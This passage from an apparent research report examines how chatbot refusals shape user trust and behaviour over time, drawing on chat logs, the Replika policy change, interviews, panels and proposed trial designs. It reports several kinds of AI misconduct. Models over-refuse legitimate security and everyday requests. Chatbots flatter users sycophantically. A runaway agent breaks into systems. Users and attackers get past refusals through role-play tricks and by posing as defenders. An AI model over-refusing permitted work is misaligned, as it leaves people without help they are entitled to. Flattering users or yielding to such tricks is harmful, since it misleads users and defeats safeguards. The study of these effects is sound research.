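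Many of the conversations came from the same persistent people. When Kireyev compared only prompts from different users, the gain fell from 7.0 points to 1.9, which could be chance. The persistent users had learned that this chatbot's refusals weren't final, so they kept trying. BLINDSPOT's simulated users got GPT-4o to carry out requests it had at first refused, and real people discovered the same weakness in the WildChat logs.

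Users often pushed back against the other models too. Across all 13 combinations, 58% of non-empty messages after a refusal retried the request, and 20% used tricks to get round the rules, such as asking the chatbot to play a character with no rules. Only 6.5% of messages after an answer used such tricks. Complaints were eight times as common after a refusal as after an answer.

Re-engagement is therefore a poor measure of trust. Kireyev argues that the true loss of satisfied users is at least as large as the measured loss, because much of the remaining re-engagement comes from people contesting the refusal. This argument is reasonable for the models with clear losses. But satisfied users can also leave after a good answer, and the logs don't record which departing users were satisfied.

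A user who abandons a conversation may also keep using the chatbot. One WildChat user sent GPT-4 Turbo the same question about a war game twice in a month. The model refused once and answered once, and the user abandoned the conversation with the refusal and continued the other. RAW records a loss for the refusal, although this person may have just opened a new window and asked again. Such restarts could be common, because in the three largest WildChat pools, about four fifths of the closely matched pairs consisted of two conversations from the same internet address.

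### What carries over to current chatbots

The newest model in the study dates from April 2025, and most are much older. Many of the users were enthusiasts and testers on free research sites, not people who depended on the chatbot for work or care. The estimates are therefore no guide to how a nurse or the carer in the earlier example would react to a refusal from a current assistant. The method is more useful than the estimates because a company can apply it to its own logs and users.

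RAW will not work for every company. Llama-2-13b-chat refused 68% of the risky requests in its pool, and it refused many kinds of request so reliably that there were few comparable answers, so Kireyev had to leave it out of the main results. RAW may work least well for the strictest policies, which may be the ones operators most want to check.

Better engineering could make this problem worse. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) describes a text-generation method that gives the same refusal every time for the prompts it selects. This consistency is good for users, but it removes the chance variation in refusals that RAW depends on. Some variation remains for now. When Jordan resent benign prompts that recent models had refused, the models answered a few of them.

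### Leaving for more than ten days

To learn whether people return to a chatbot, researchers need logs that identify users over weeks. *A Conversation Analysis of Non-Progress and Coping Strategies* (Li, Yeh and colleagues, 2020) uses such a log, covering 1,685 people who used a Taiwanese bank's chatbot on Facebook Messenger between May and July 2017. The chatbot answered general questions about topics like exchange rates and credit cards. In 9.4% of exchanges, it failed to understand a reasonable message and either said so or answered the wrong question.

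The chatbot was far simpler than a current assistant, and in these cases it failed to understand users rather than refusing their requests. These failures most resemble knowledge-based refusals, as do the breakdowns in Følstad and colleagues' experiment.

Li and colleagues counted a person as having abandoned the chatbot if they stayed away for more than ten days. They chose this limit because about four fifths of the people who came back did so within ten days. It seems to have been a good choice, since 94.5% of those who had stayed away that long by the end of June didn't return during the rest of the log. After a failure, people did the following:

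| Response | Share (%) |
|---|---|
| Reworded or repeated the message | 35.1 |
| Left the subject but returned to it within ten days | 27.2 |
| Abandoned the chatbot | 17.6 |
| Kept using the chatbot but avoided the subject for more than ten days | 13.5 |
| Left the conversation but returned within ten days | 6.7 |

The fourth row matches what the carer did with questions about medicines. A company that counted only active users would have missed 13.5% of the responses in this log, nearly as many as the outright departures. To detect them, it would have to track whether people return to a subject after an exchange about it goes wrong.

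People seem more likely to abandon a chatbot after repeated failures. In this study, they left after 14.9% of first failures and 25.9% of second failures in a row. RAW cites another figure from the study, that 45% of abandonments followed a single failure. Many abandonments were bound to follow the first failure because most people never had a second in a row, so the rate after each failure is a better guide to how likely people are to leave.

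Even that rate doesn't show how many people left because of the failure. Users averaged only 1.7 sessions with the chatbot, so many would have stayed away after one visit even if everything had gone well. The study reports how often people left after a failure but doesn't compare this with how often similar people left after a success. Those who reached a second failure were also a different group, because they had chosen to try again after the first. They were probably more patient, which makes the higher rate of leaving after the second failure more striking.

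*Predicting and Exploring Abandonment Signals in a Banking Task-Oriented Chatbot Service* later used logs from 1,373 users of a banking chatbot to train a model to predict which people were about to leave, and the model reached an F1 of 0.80 for abandonment. A company could use such a model to offer help in time, but the signs that predict leaving may not cause it. For example, people with difficult questions may be the ones who both reword a message twice and leave, in which case rewording would predict leaving without causing it.

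### When the policy changes overnight

A sudden change of policy can serve as a natural experiment on a larger scale. The new rule applies to everyone at once, regardless of what they ask, so researchers can compare the same community before and after the change. This comparison also comes closer than RAW to judging a policy, because people react to the new rule as a whole rather than to one reply.

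The best-studied case is Replika, an AI companion app. In February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered the app's developer to stop processing Italians' data, partly because minors could reach sexual content. The company then removed erotic role-play for users everywhere without warning. Companions that had engaged in it the day before now replied, "let's change the subject." In this report's terms, the company widened the coverage of its refusal policy and worded the new refusals bluntly.

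In *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (2024), De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues used software to classify the mood of 12,793 posts from Replika forums on Reddit in January and February 2023. Negative posts rose from 23 to 141 a day, and positive posts from 24 to 60 a day. Posts mentioning refunds rose from 3 to 321, and those mentioning mental health problems rose from 4 to 63, or from 0.13% to 0.65% of all posts.

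The share of negative posts rose by 11 percentage points after the unpopular change. It fell by 1 point over the same weeks of 2022 and by 4 points after a different Replika update in June 2023, so neither the season nor updates in general can explain the rise. The rise lasted nearly a month, much longer than any laboratory session. The researchers read 100 of the posts that the software had classified as sad, and 60 linked the sadness to changes in the companion.

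But the number of posts per day quadrupled, so the people posting in late February may not have been the same people who posted in January. Contented users had little reason to post, and users who had quietly left the app may not have posted either. De Freitas and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison can't prove that the update caused the distress. It also can't show how many people stopped using Replika or trusted it less. The company restored the feature for existing users on 24 March, so a study that continued into April could have tested whether the mood recovered. A recovery would have strengthened the case that the policy was responsible.

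People whose requests the new rule did not block also objected. Only subscribers had access to erotic role-play, but users of the free version complained that their companions' personalities had changed. A test of the new policy that scored only responses to sexual requests would have missed these complaints.

### Changes on other platforms

The same researchers later extended this work to the launch of GPT-5, when OpenAI replaced a model that many people had grown attached to. In *Identity Continuity in Long-Term Embodied AI Relationships* (2026), they combined 54,861 posts about the two events with seven surveys of 1,452 people and found more negative language, talk of loss and wishes to have the old version back. Replacing a model isn't a refusal, so the GPT-5 result mainly shows that people resent losing something they relied on, whether or not a safety rule caused the loss.

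*Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) makes the widest comparison. It lists 30 occasions between 2023 and 2026 when a company changed or withdrew an AI that people used for companionship. For 19 of them, it analyses about 7 million Reddit posts and comments, from 90 days before the change to 14 days after, using three unrelated forums, including one about films, to allow for general shifts in mood. On average, the odds that a post expressed anxiety rose immediately by 10.1%, and the odds that it expressed stress rose by 5.8%. Suicidal language seems to have risen by about 11.5%, though that estimate is less certain. The stress then faded slowly.

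Five of the 30 changes resemble a stricter refusal policy, because they narrowed what people could say or receive while leaving the chatbot available. One was Character.AI's restriction of romantic and mature conversations for teenagers. The companies did not give users adequate notice of any of the five. Do and colleagues did not estimate their effect separately, but they found that reactions were worse when a change removed something that had sustained the relationship, and they judged that all five did so. Loneliness also rose more when the company offered no practical help with the change, such as temporary access to the old version.

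These averages probably overstate the harm of an ordinary policy change. The researchers included only changes that had provoked documented complaints, except when people lost access altogether, so they left out any stricter rule that nobody minded. People who join a Reddit forum about their AI companion are also likely to be more attached to it than most users.

Users' complaints are also an unreliable guide to what a company changed. *Technically Love* (2026), a study of Reddit posts about romances with AI, found that people often blamed shorter or shallower replies on a new model or a stricter filter. One user asked whether the filter had been "reinforced this month". Such users may sometimes have been right, but *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), a clinical assessment of successive GPT models, concluded that empathy had not changed, although users had complained that newer models lacked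 it. Researchers who rely on complaints to establish the date or nature of a policy change could therefore study a change that never happened.

### ChatGPT's safety routing

In September 2025, OpenAI began testing a system that sends some ChatGPT messages to a different model. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said that a reasoning model or GPT-5 might take over to handle conversations that touched on sensitive and emotional topics with extra care (quoted in Willison, 2025). The switch was temporary and applied to single messages. The Decoder reported that the switch became obvious only if users asked which model was answering.

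Routing a conversation to a new model isn't strictly a refusal, since the person still gets a reply, but it can amount to one by Tang and colleagues' definition if the new model steers away from a conversation that the old one would have continued. Some users complained that the routing interrupted established conversations. Do and colleagues include it in their list of 30 changes, but their averages combine it with events as different as the closure of a whole service, so they can't show the effect of the routing alone.

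OpenAI could use its own logs to measure how its router affects what people do later. If the router gives each message a score and acts only on those above a fixed threshold, messages just below the threshold will be much like those just above it. Comparing what the people who sent each kind did over the following weeks would come close to an experiment. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design and use it, for example, to compare students who narrowly passed an exam with students who narrowly failed.

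The same approach could measure refusals by safety classifiers. RAW needs a system that sometimes gives different verdicts on the same request, but a threshold design works even if the classifier's verdict never varies, as long as enough requests score close to the threshold. It would reveal little about requests far above the threshold, such as a plain request for a nerve agent, but developers don't need to know how many users they lose by refusing those. The log would also have to cover each account for weeks and record which subjects the person came back to. Public collections such as LMSYS-Chat-1M, which has no user identifiers or dates, can't support that.

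## Interviews, surveys and panels of users

Logs show that some people leave after a refusal and others push back, but researchers have to ask users what the refusal meant to them. Interviews have produced the most detailed accounts of refusals. Panels, in which researchers question the same people repeatedly, cover more people and longer periods, but researchers have made little use of them to study refusals.

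Tang and colleagues conducted the fullest interviews. After surveying 53 people, they interviewed six users and ten mental health professionals from that group by video call. The users described refusals they had experienced. Each professional chose two or three of six written cases and discussed whether the chatbot had responded well.

The survey respondents expected refusals to do less harm in the long term than in the short term, but only 13 of the 32 users had encountered a refusal while seeking support. The interviews are more informative because they include people's own accounts of what happened before and after a refusal.

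### From expectation to aftermath

Tang and colleagues divide the experience of a refusal into five phases: what the person expects beforehand, the moment the chatbot declines, the wording it uses, the referral to other help, and what the person does afterwards. Safety tests mostly measure the second phase, and rating studies mostly measure the third.

People can form expectations of a chatbot before they first use it. One man came to think of ChatGPT as a friend because of newspaper articles and acquaintances who described their wonderful conversations with it. When it declined to discuss something, he got angry as he would with a friend, and later said he had felt he was losing one. Another participant regarded the chatbot as a tool but still felt "kind of betrayed" when it wouldn't help in an online quarrel.

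Tang and colleagues argue that the rest of the product's design contributes to such reactions. Training gives the chatbot a warm tone, and nobody explains its limits until the user runs into one. If they are right, the same refusal does more damage after weeks of intimate conversation than after less intimate exchanges. A developer could then make refusals less hurtful without changing when or how the chatbot refuses.

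Participants in both groups wanted those limits explained at the start. One clinician compared this with telling every new patient that she must act if she thinks they are going to kill themselves. Another suggested listing warning signs that the chatbot was becoming harmful, as a medicine label lists side effects. But the interviewers had shown participants six design recommendations drawn from the survey, which may have produced some of the agreement.

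Several users felt that the chatbot had misjudged them when it refused. One man remarked that a single drink now tired him more than two had when he was young, and the chatbot replied that it couldn't give medical advice. He no longer felt it was on his side and began to wonder what would happen to the information he had given it. A woman exploring ritual uses of a prayer felt insulted when the chatbot told her it couldn't break curses for her. These users seem to have lost moral trust more than performance trust. Nahar and colleagues couldn't have found this loss with their knowledge-based refusals.

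Both of these users would have preferred a question about what they meant. Clinicians described a more formal version of this questioning. They ask a suicidal patient about plan, intent and means, and become more concerned with each answer that points to danger. These accounts slightly support the Empathic Ethical Disobedience Gym's assumption that people tolerate clarifying questions, though people may not tolerate five in a row.

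### Blunt refusals and disguised ones

One woman in the study manages a disability and spends a lot of time with chatbots. The first blunt refusals she received made her feel ashamed. Soft refusals, which change the subject, seemed gentler, but over time she learned to spot the stock phrases inside paragraphs that appeared to continue the conversation. She came to prefer blunt refusals because she could tell that something she said had triggered the system. She said a soft refusal "pollutes the voice of the thing that's supposed to support you".

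Her account is the first sign that the high ratings for partial compliance in Zheng and colleagues' experiment might not last. But it comes from one person, and she described replies that changed the subject, which partial compliance doesn't do.

The same woman liked a refusal from Replika that said it was still learning how to talk about the topic. Users generally preferred wording like this, which faults the system, to wording that blamed them. But if a rule blocked the topic, the wording was misleading. Another user suggested an alternative that avoids this problem, in which the chatbot says that it is an AI, that it makes mistakes, and that it is holding back because a mistake here could hurt.

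### Disagreement over referrals

Many refusals end with advice to see a professional or call a crisis line. The clinicians mostly supported this, though they also saw a drawback. One reasoned that deferring to human help is safest because nobody can predict how a distressed person will interpret a chatbot's reply. Another said that a person who gets only a crisis number may feel that the AI is hanging up on them.

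The users were divided over being told to seek help, partly according to whether they could use it. The man who had thought of ChatGPT as a friend was angry and sad when it told him to seek help, but he later thought it had done the right thing and wished he had listened earlier. He lives ten minutes from a hospital and crisis centre. The woman with a disability was wary of 988, the US crisis line, because it had checked her location and because a call can bring police to the door. The man who had mentioned his drinking felt infantilised by advice to see a doctor, which he could obviously have thought of himself.

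Clinicians and users also answered from different positions. The clinicians, who have a professional duty to avoid harm, were judging other people's cases, while the users had to live with the result. Tang and colleagues point out that people often turn to chatbots because they distrust professional care or can't get it. A referral sends these people back to an option they have already ruled out. It may still be the best available reply, but we can't call it a success without knowing whether the person reached any help, which the study didn't measure.

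Developers may not be free to drop referrals to crisis services. A California law, SB 243, requires operators of companion chatbots to refer users who express suicidal thoughts. Developers could still change how the chatbot makes the referral. One clinician proposed asking which of two services the user would be more likely to use, so that the user makes a choice instead of receiving a number.

### Changing one's mind about a refusal

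A questionnaire on the evening of the refusal would have recorded the first man's anger but not his later approval. His opinion changed in the direction the survey respondents predicted for the long term. This doesn't prove that the refusal helped him, because people also revise their memories to make sense of what they did next.

Another participant came to accept a refusal as a machine trying to be safe, but added, "I still felt like nobody could help me." An evaluator who asked only whether the refusal was legitimate would count it as a success, even though the participant was left without help. The woman who had asked about prayer moved to Google's Gemini, which gave her some guidance, though it was shallower than she wanted. In ChatGPT's logs, she would look the same as someone who no longer needed to talk.

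A therapist who has to report a client's suicidal intent often meets the same anger. One clinician said such clients may say they will never tell her anything again, and that she then relies on their relationship to win back their trust. She doubted an AI could do this. A colleague was more hopeful and suggested the chatbot could check in later, ask whom the person had called and, if they had called nobody, encourage them to call someone then.

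### What sixteen interviews can support

A few interviews can show that a reaction exists and suggest why. They are also fairly likely to turn up common reactions. If 30% of users share a reaction, a random group of six has an 88% chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.7⁶). If only 10% share it, the chance falls to 47%, so Tang and colleagues' account could easily miss reactions that matter to a sizeable minority.

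A sample of six users is too small to show how common a preference is. If one of the six prefers blunt refusals, the 95% confidence interval for the true share runs from under 1% to 64%, and that assumes a random sample. These six were volunteers from the United States who used chatbots for mental health support. People who had given up on chatbots after a refusal were less likely to be among them, which probably makes adapting to a refusal look more common, and leaving less common, than it is.

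The findings are most useful as a source of questions for larger studies. For example, an experimenter could show people soft refusals for several weeks and ask repeatedly whether they had noticed any. Researchers probably wouldn't have thought to do this from the ratings alone.

### A month with Snapchat's My AI

Interviews rely on memory, but researchers can also question people while their views are forming. In *Trust as a Situated User State in Social LLM-Based Chatbots*, Landerberg, Flatmo and Said (2026) followed 27 people who used My AI, the chatbot inside the messaging app Snapchat, for four weeks in 2024. The researchers used their own networks to recruit Swedes and Norwegians aged 18 to 30 who had little experience of My AI. Participants used it as they liked and answered open questions after one week, at the midpoint and at the end. Twenty-five completed all three rounds.

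Participants' trust changed in different directions. Some found it more natural to ask My AI things as the weeks passed and discovered new uses for it. Others grew more critical as they noticed inaccuracies, advertising or a lack of openness about data. Several said they would stop using it after the study because they didn't trust it. A company that tracked only average trust could miss these opposite changes.

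The My AI study shows how people respond to a chatbot's limits, though refusals were not its subject. Participants who treated My AI as a search tool compared it with other AI systems and were often disappointed. Those who treated it as a social chatbot were more tolerant of imprecise answers. In Tang and colleagues' interviews, the same social expectation made refusals feel like betrayal. The two findings are compatible, because an imprecise answer is a lapse in skill, while a refusal can seem like a withdrawal of friendship. The My AI study couldn't test this explanation because no participant formed a strong bond with the chatbot.

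Nearly all participants were unsure what Snapchat did with their conversations, and many held back personal information as a result. One used the chatbot only for inspiration because it gave no sources to check. Distrust could cause refusals as well as result from them. If a nurse left her job out of a question because she was unsure what would happen to her data, the chatbot would have less context and might refuse her more often.

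### A ten-month decline

*From Creepiness to Delegation*, by Ehrhardt, describes the longest panel, which began with 1,007 people in the United States. Participants answered six rounds of questions, about two months apart, from late 2024 to mid-2025. The questions covered their trust in their favourite AI and their willingness to let AI make decisions and do tasks. Ehrhardt works at the Leibniz-Institut für Wissensmedien (IWM), a German research institute.

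A summary from WRKdefined, a podcast network, appears to cover the same panel, since the number of rounds, length and size match. It reports that people became less willing to delegate tasks to AI and to disclose information to it. The decline was pronounced for personal activities, while delegation of professional writing stayed fairly stable.

WRKdefined interprets this as calibration. That may be right, but if AI improved over those ten months, a falling willingness to use it could equally reflect growing undertrust. People may also delegate less without trusting AI less. IWM's *When and how do we decide to use AI?* (2026), an account of Ehrhardt's doctoral research, reports that using AI, following its advice and leaving decisions to it all depend on more than trust.

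A trend like this could easily pass for an effect of refusals. Suppose a company makes its chatbot stricter about health, and over the next ten months the share of its users willing to discuss their health with it falls from 60% to 50%. The company might blame the new policy for all 10 points. But suppose that the share at a similar service, whose policy didn't change, falls from 58% to 51% over the same months. The better estimate subtracts the second change from the first:

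effect of the policy = (50 − 60) − (51 − 58) = −3 points

Economists call this a difference-in-differences estimate. It is accurate only if the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the new policy. If the company used its own customers' work emails, which the policy doesn't affect, as the comparison, it would attribute to the policy a difference that would have appeared anyway. In the panel, willingness to delegate personal tasks fell much more than willingness to delegate professional writing.

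The background trend also depends on what researchers measure and whom they study. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (2025) compared two survey waves on uses of AI such as hiring and decisions about releasing prisoners. The share of responses calling AI "not acceptable at all" rose from 23.87% to 30.09%. But *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), which analyses about 825,000 interactions donated by 300 users, found that these users turned to ChatGPT for a growing range of purposes, including health, and disclosed personal data more often.

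People may say they are less willing to confide in AI while confiding in it more. The donors could also differ from the survey respondents, since people with years of ChatGPT history to donate have kept using it. A company that took its comparison figures from a published survey could even correct in the wrong direction. It needs a comparison group of similar users who answer the same questions in the same months. *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent* (2025) came close to this, following 149 participants over five weeks, 60 of them in a baseline-use group.

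Losing participants can also create a trend. Only 434 of the 1,007 people took part in the last round of the ten-month panel, although the researchers offered a bonus for completing all six rounds. The real decline was larger than the measured one if people who had come to dislike AI dropped out first, but smaller if keen users got bored with the questions and left.

Ehrhardt's analysis deals with part of this problem by comparing each person's answers with that person's own average. Researchers could do the same for refusals by asking in every round how many a person had met since the previous round, then testing whether trust fell after periods with more refusals than usual for that person. A nurse who meets refusals daily would be compared with herself rather than with a student who never sees one. Changes in people's lives would still be a problem, because someone going through a bad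 month may ask more sensitive questions, meet more refusals and trust everything less.

### Professionals whose work sounds dangerous

People whose work repeatedly triggers refusals know a refusal policy better than most. The clearest accounts come from computer security, where defenders must describe attacks in the same words attackers use. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) examined 2,390 prompts from a competition in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers, and found that models systematically refused legitimate requests containing security-sensitive terms.

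Some professionals reword their requests, as many users in the chatbot logs did. In *À force de verrouiller leurs IA* (2026), an article from the French technology site Begeek, security researchers complain about inconsistent refusals and the time they lose negotiating with models. Defenders who learn which phrasings get through have also found a weakness that attackers can use. Rewording is of little use when an AI agent is working alone, because nobody is there to rephrase the request mid-task.

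Begeek reports that some researchers have switched to open models, including Chinese ones, that they can run on their own machines. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, did this in an emergency in July 2026. According to CNA's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent*, leading American models declined to analyse data from a break-in by a runaway AI agent because they couldn't tell a defender from an attacker, so the company used GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese firm Zhipu AI.

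OpenAI then admitted Hugging Face to its trusted access programme. This changed the policy for one customer but may not have repaired the trust. Hugging Face's co-founder Clement Delangue concluded publicly that all defenders, not just "a few selected ones", need powerful models without restrictions. However, the developers have a reason to be cautious, as CNA notes that attackers in recent breaches had tricked models by posing as defenders.

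Giving up is the hardest response to observe. An analyst who goes back to examining malware by hand after a third refusal sends no more requests and is less interesting to journalists than one who switches to a Chinese model. These accounts therefore can't show how many professionals respond in each way.

Refusals evidently haven't driven IT and security professionals away from AI altogether. Journal of Accountancy's *As AI use in cybersecurity rises, so do the risks* reports a survey by the SANS Institute, a training company, in which active use of AI among these professionals rose from 50% to 78% in a year. But that figure still includes anyone who switched from an American model to an open one. In the same survey, 63% of practitioners reported significant shortcomings in AI for detecting and responding to threats, up from 45%, but refusals weren't counted separately.

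*The safety penalty*, from Cisco's security research arm, Talos, advises organisations to monitor how often their models refuse. Cisco sells security products and has an interest in the subject, but the advice is sensible. An employer that kept such a record could also ask staff what they did after each refusal, and so learn about analysts who gave up.

A survey could do the same across professions. It would be better to ask about each person's most recent refusal than the most memorable, since people remember the refusals that made them angry. The survey should also include clinicians and writers, who might give up where a security researcher would switch to another model. A hospital may forbid staff to put patients' details into an outside model, and a novelist may not know how to run a model at home.

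## Trials lasting weeks or months, and how to design one for refusals

A randomized trial can estimate what people would have done under a different refusal policy, because chance decides which policy each person gets and the groups are otherwise alike on average. A survey can only show what people did after the refusals they got. No published trial lasting weeks appears to have varied refusals, but some trials have varied related features of a chatbot, and others ran into problems that a trial of refusals would share.

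### A tutor that withholds answers

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) describes the nearest equivalent, a trial of AI mathematics tutors at a Turkish high school. Nearly 1,000 students attended four 90-minute sessions over a semester. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, the students practised, and then they took an exam without help. During practice, some classes used a GPT-4 chatbot that gave the answer to anyone who asked. Others used a version instructed to give hints and withhold the answer, and the rest had only their books and notes.

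The table gives average scores as a percentage of full marks, calculated from the trial's regression results.

| Help during practice | Practice score | Exam score |
|---|---|---|
| Books and notes | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| Chatbot that gives answers | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| Chatbot that gives hints | 64.5 | 31.7 |

Students did better in practice with either chatbot than with books, but a trial that ended there would have missed that those who had used the answer-giving chatbot did worst in the exam. Giving hints instead of answers prevented that harm but didn't raise exam scores above those of students with books. Students with the answer-giving chatbot didn't think they had learned less, and those with the hinting one thought they had done better in the exam than they had.

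The trial doesn't isolate the effect of withholding answers, because teachers also gave the hinting chatbot correct solutions. The other chatbot was right only 51% of the time when the researchers asked it for answers. Most of its mistakes were logical errors, and these had no clear effect on exam scores. Bastani and colleagues therefore conclude that students did worse mainly because they relied on the chatbot instead of working through the problems. Each exam came straight after practice, so the trial measured learning within a session, not over months. A student can also benefit from working out an answer alone, which is rarely true of a carer who needs to know a safe dose.

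### Three or four weeks with an assistant

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. The researchers asked the 981 participants to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day, though not everyone did. They assigned each person to one of nine conditions, which combined text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice with personal, non-personal or open-ended conversation. People who used ChatGPT more each day ended the trial lonelier and more dependent on it. But the researchers didn't assign people to different amounts of use, so the link doesn't show that heavy use caused the loneliness.

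The paper also reports that, after adjusting for usage time, people with a voice version were less lonely than people with text. That adjustment is risky because the version affected usage time, which averaged 4.35 minutes a day with text and 6.16 with the engaging voice. Someone who types to a chatbot for six minutes may be keener to use it than someone who talks to it for six minutes, so comparing people with equal use partly undoes the randomization. *How a Chatbot's Response Style Shapes a Classroom* (2026), which cites the trial, says that the assigned conditions had no significant effect. But with about 109 people per condition, a comparison of two conditions could reliably detect only differences of about 0.38 standard deviations or more, so smaller effects remain possible.

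In *Persuasion at First Sight?* (Ischen, Araujo and colleagues, 2024), a study mainly about trust, people asked a virtual assistant for a recipe every weekday for three weeks. Average trust barely changed, from 4.76 out of 7 after the first week to 4.81 after the third. Everyone used the same assistant, so the study couldn't compare policies. Participants earned a bonus for completing at least 80% of the daily conversations, and they completed an average of 4.7 out of 5 a week. The bonus was reasonable for that study, but a trial of refusals must measure who stops using the chatbot, and paying people to continue would hide that.

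*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to the design needed to study refusals. The researchers varied one trait of a model, how strongly it tried to build a personal relationship with the user, across five levels. They assigned each of 2,028 British adults to one of these versions for a short conversation every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 people had one conversation and answered questions a month later, so the researchers could compare repeated use with a single exposure.

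In the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the distant ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, this gap had shrunk by 62%, because people tired of the relationship-seeking versions and warmed to the distant ones. Ratings of helpfulness showed no such change. If refusals work similarly, a gentle tone may lose much of its advantage over a month, while offering a useful alternative to the refused request keeps its value.

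The most appealing versions were moderately relationship-seeking, and a trial of only the two extremes would not have shown this. A trial of refusals should therefore include more than two levels of strictness if resources allow.

### Why satisfaction and retention are poor targets

Before choosing a design, an operator has to decide what the policy should improve. Companies already collect satisfaction ratings and track which users come back, so these outcomes are the easiest to use. But these measures can be badly misleading, as shown by research on sycophancy, the tendency of AI models to flatter users or agree with them too readily.

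*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. Its three experiments had 2,405 participants. In one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either endorsed or criticized what they had done. Those it endorsed felt 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to make amends than those it criticized. They also rated its answers 9% higher, trusted it 8% to 9% more and were 13% more inclined to use it again. A company choosing between the two chatbots by satisfaction, retention or stated trust would keep the flattering one.

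Gadget's *What happens when AI disagrees with you?* describes a University of Michigan study in which 482 American adults made a choice in a hypothetical dilemma, such as whether to forgive a partner who had cheated. An AI then agreed with their reasoning or challenged it. Agreement made people more confident in their choice. Disagreement didn't significantly reduce their confidence, but the people the AI challenged saw it as more machine-like and were less interested in using it for similar conversations.

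The two studies are compatible. Cheng and colleagues didn't test a neutral chatbot, so the difference between their groups could come entirely from endorsement making people surer of themselves, as agreement did in the Michigan study. Neither study included refusals, and the Michigan dilemmas had no right answer, so people weren't necessarily wrong to dismiss the AI's challenge. But a refusal can also come across as disagreement. If people react to refusals as they did to the challenge, a warranted and well-explained refusal may leave the user unconvinced and less likely to return, and it would count as a failure under a retention target.

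Preferences for agreeable AI can also last beyond one conversation. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) followed 1,364 people for three weeks in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. Some discussed personal matters every other day with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI, and a control group had no AI. People using the sycophantic AI continued to rate it as more understanding and helpful than people using the neutral AI rated theirs, but they were less satisfied with their real social lives (5.51 against 5.70 out of 7). When 500 other people tried all three styles, 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. If users could pick their own refusal policy, many might similarly choose the one that feels best, even when another would serve them better.

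Making the whole model warmer could also make its answers less accurate. Business Standard describes an April 2026 study in *Nature* in which five models trained to sound warmer did worse on medical knowledge and endorsed more false beliefs. A developer who softens refusals this way should recheck the model's answers as well as its refusals.

Better outcome measures, like Bastani and colleagues' exam, test what people can do afterwards. A trial of refusals could record whether people found safe help elsewhere, whether they still ask about subjects the chatbot handles well, and whether they can predict what it will refuse. Satisfaction is still worth measuring, because people who hate a policy may switch to a less safe product, but it shouldn't decide the result.

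### Randomizing people or refusals

In the simplest design, the operator assigns each user to one refusal policy for weeks and then compares all the users in each group, whether or not they met a refusal. This estimates the effect of living under one policy instead of another, including the effects of what people learn, avoid or hear from others during that time. RAW estimates only the effect of a single refusal on whether the people who received it sent another message.

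People in different groups may talk to each other. If a nurse tells a colleague in another group which wording gets an answer, the colleague's behaviour no longer reflects only the policy they were assigned. Bastani and colleagues assigned whole classes to a tutor, and an operator could assign whole wards or companies to a policy. This keeps most of the talk within a group, but it requires more participants.

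An operator could also keep refusing the same requests but randomize the wording each time, for example whether the refusal gives a reason. Statisticians call this a micro-randomized trial. It is efficient because one person may supply several comparisons, and it avoids answering any request that the policy would refuse. It suits short-term outcomes, such as whether the person rewords the request or returns to the subject within ten days.

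Randomizing each refusal separately is less suited to measuring long-term trust. Nobody in the trial experiences a policy that always gives reasons, and a chatbot that explains only some of its refusals may seem unpredictable, which could reduce trust whatever the wording. An operator who wants both kinds of evidence could assign a third of users to refusals that always give a reason, a third to refusals that never do, and a third to refusals where a coin flip decides each time. If the last group trusts the chatbot less than both other groups do, the inconsistency itself is probably reducing trust.

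### Giving everyone the same policy at the end

Differences between groups during a trial reflect both what people have learned and how the chatbot is responding to them now. For example, after six weeks, nurses might ask two questions a week about doses under a strict policy and five under a lenient one. Some of that gap may be learned avoidance, but some may arise because a refusal leaves nurses with no answer to follow up on.

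To separate the two, the operator can put both groups on the lenient policy for the final two weeks. If the nurses who had the strict policy now ask 3.5 questions a week while the others still ask five, the remaining gap of 1.5 comes from what they learned earlier. Bastani and colleagues did something similar when they took the chatbots away and gave everyone the same exam.

The gap will usually shrink as people discover the new policy, so the first days matter most and the operator should measure the gap daily. The rate at which it shrinks shows how long a bad reputation lasts after a policy improves. That reputation might last a long time for people like the carer, who had stopped asking about medicines and so had no way to discover a change. The comparison should still include people who stopped using the chatbot, with their questions counted as zero.

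### Predicting months from days

Few companies will wait six months before deciding on a policy. They could instead use a surrogate, a short-term measure that predicts the long-term outcome:

predicted long-term effect = effect on the surrogate × long-term change per unit of the surrogate

Suppose constructive refusals raise the share of people who return to a refused subject within ten days from 50% to 60%, and that in older logs, people who returned were 30 percentage points more likely to be using the chatbot for that subject six months later. The predicted effect on six-month use is 0.10 × 30, or 3 percentage points.

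This prediction relies on two strong assumptions. The first is that returning causes later use, rather than just being something persistent people do. The second is that the policy affects the long-term outcome only through its effect on returning. Partial compliance could easily violate the second assumption. People might come back in the first week because they like the answers, then leave in the third month when they find out what the answers left out.

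The existing trials include surrogates that would have failed. Students using the answer-giving tutor scored higher in practice than students using books, but lower on the exam. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, results from the first session overstated how much more engaging people would later find the friendly versions, though early ratings of helpfulness were a better guide. A company could test a surrogate by checking whether it would have predicted the long-term results of several past policy changes. If it fails for one kind of change, such as a new wording, the company shouldn't use it for another change of that kind.

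### When earlier refusals decide who is refused later

A refusal can change what a person asks next, and therefore whether they are refused again. As a result, random assignment no longer ensures that the people who reach a second or third refusal are alike across groups.

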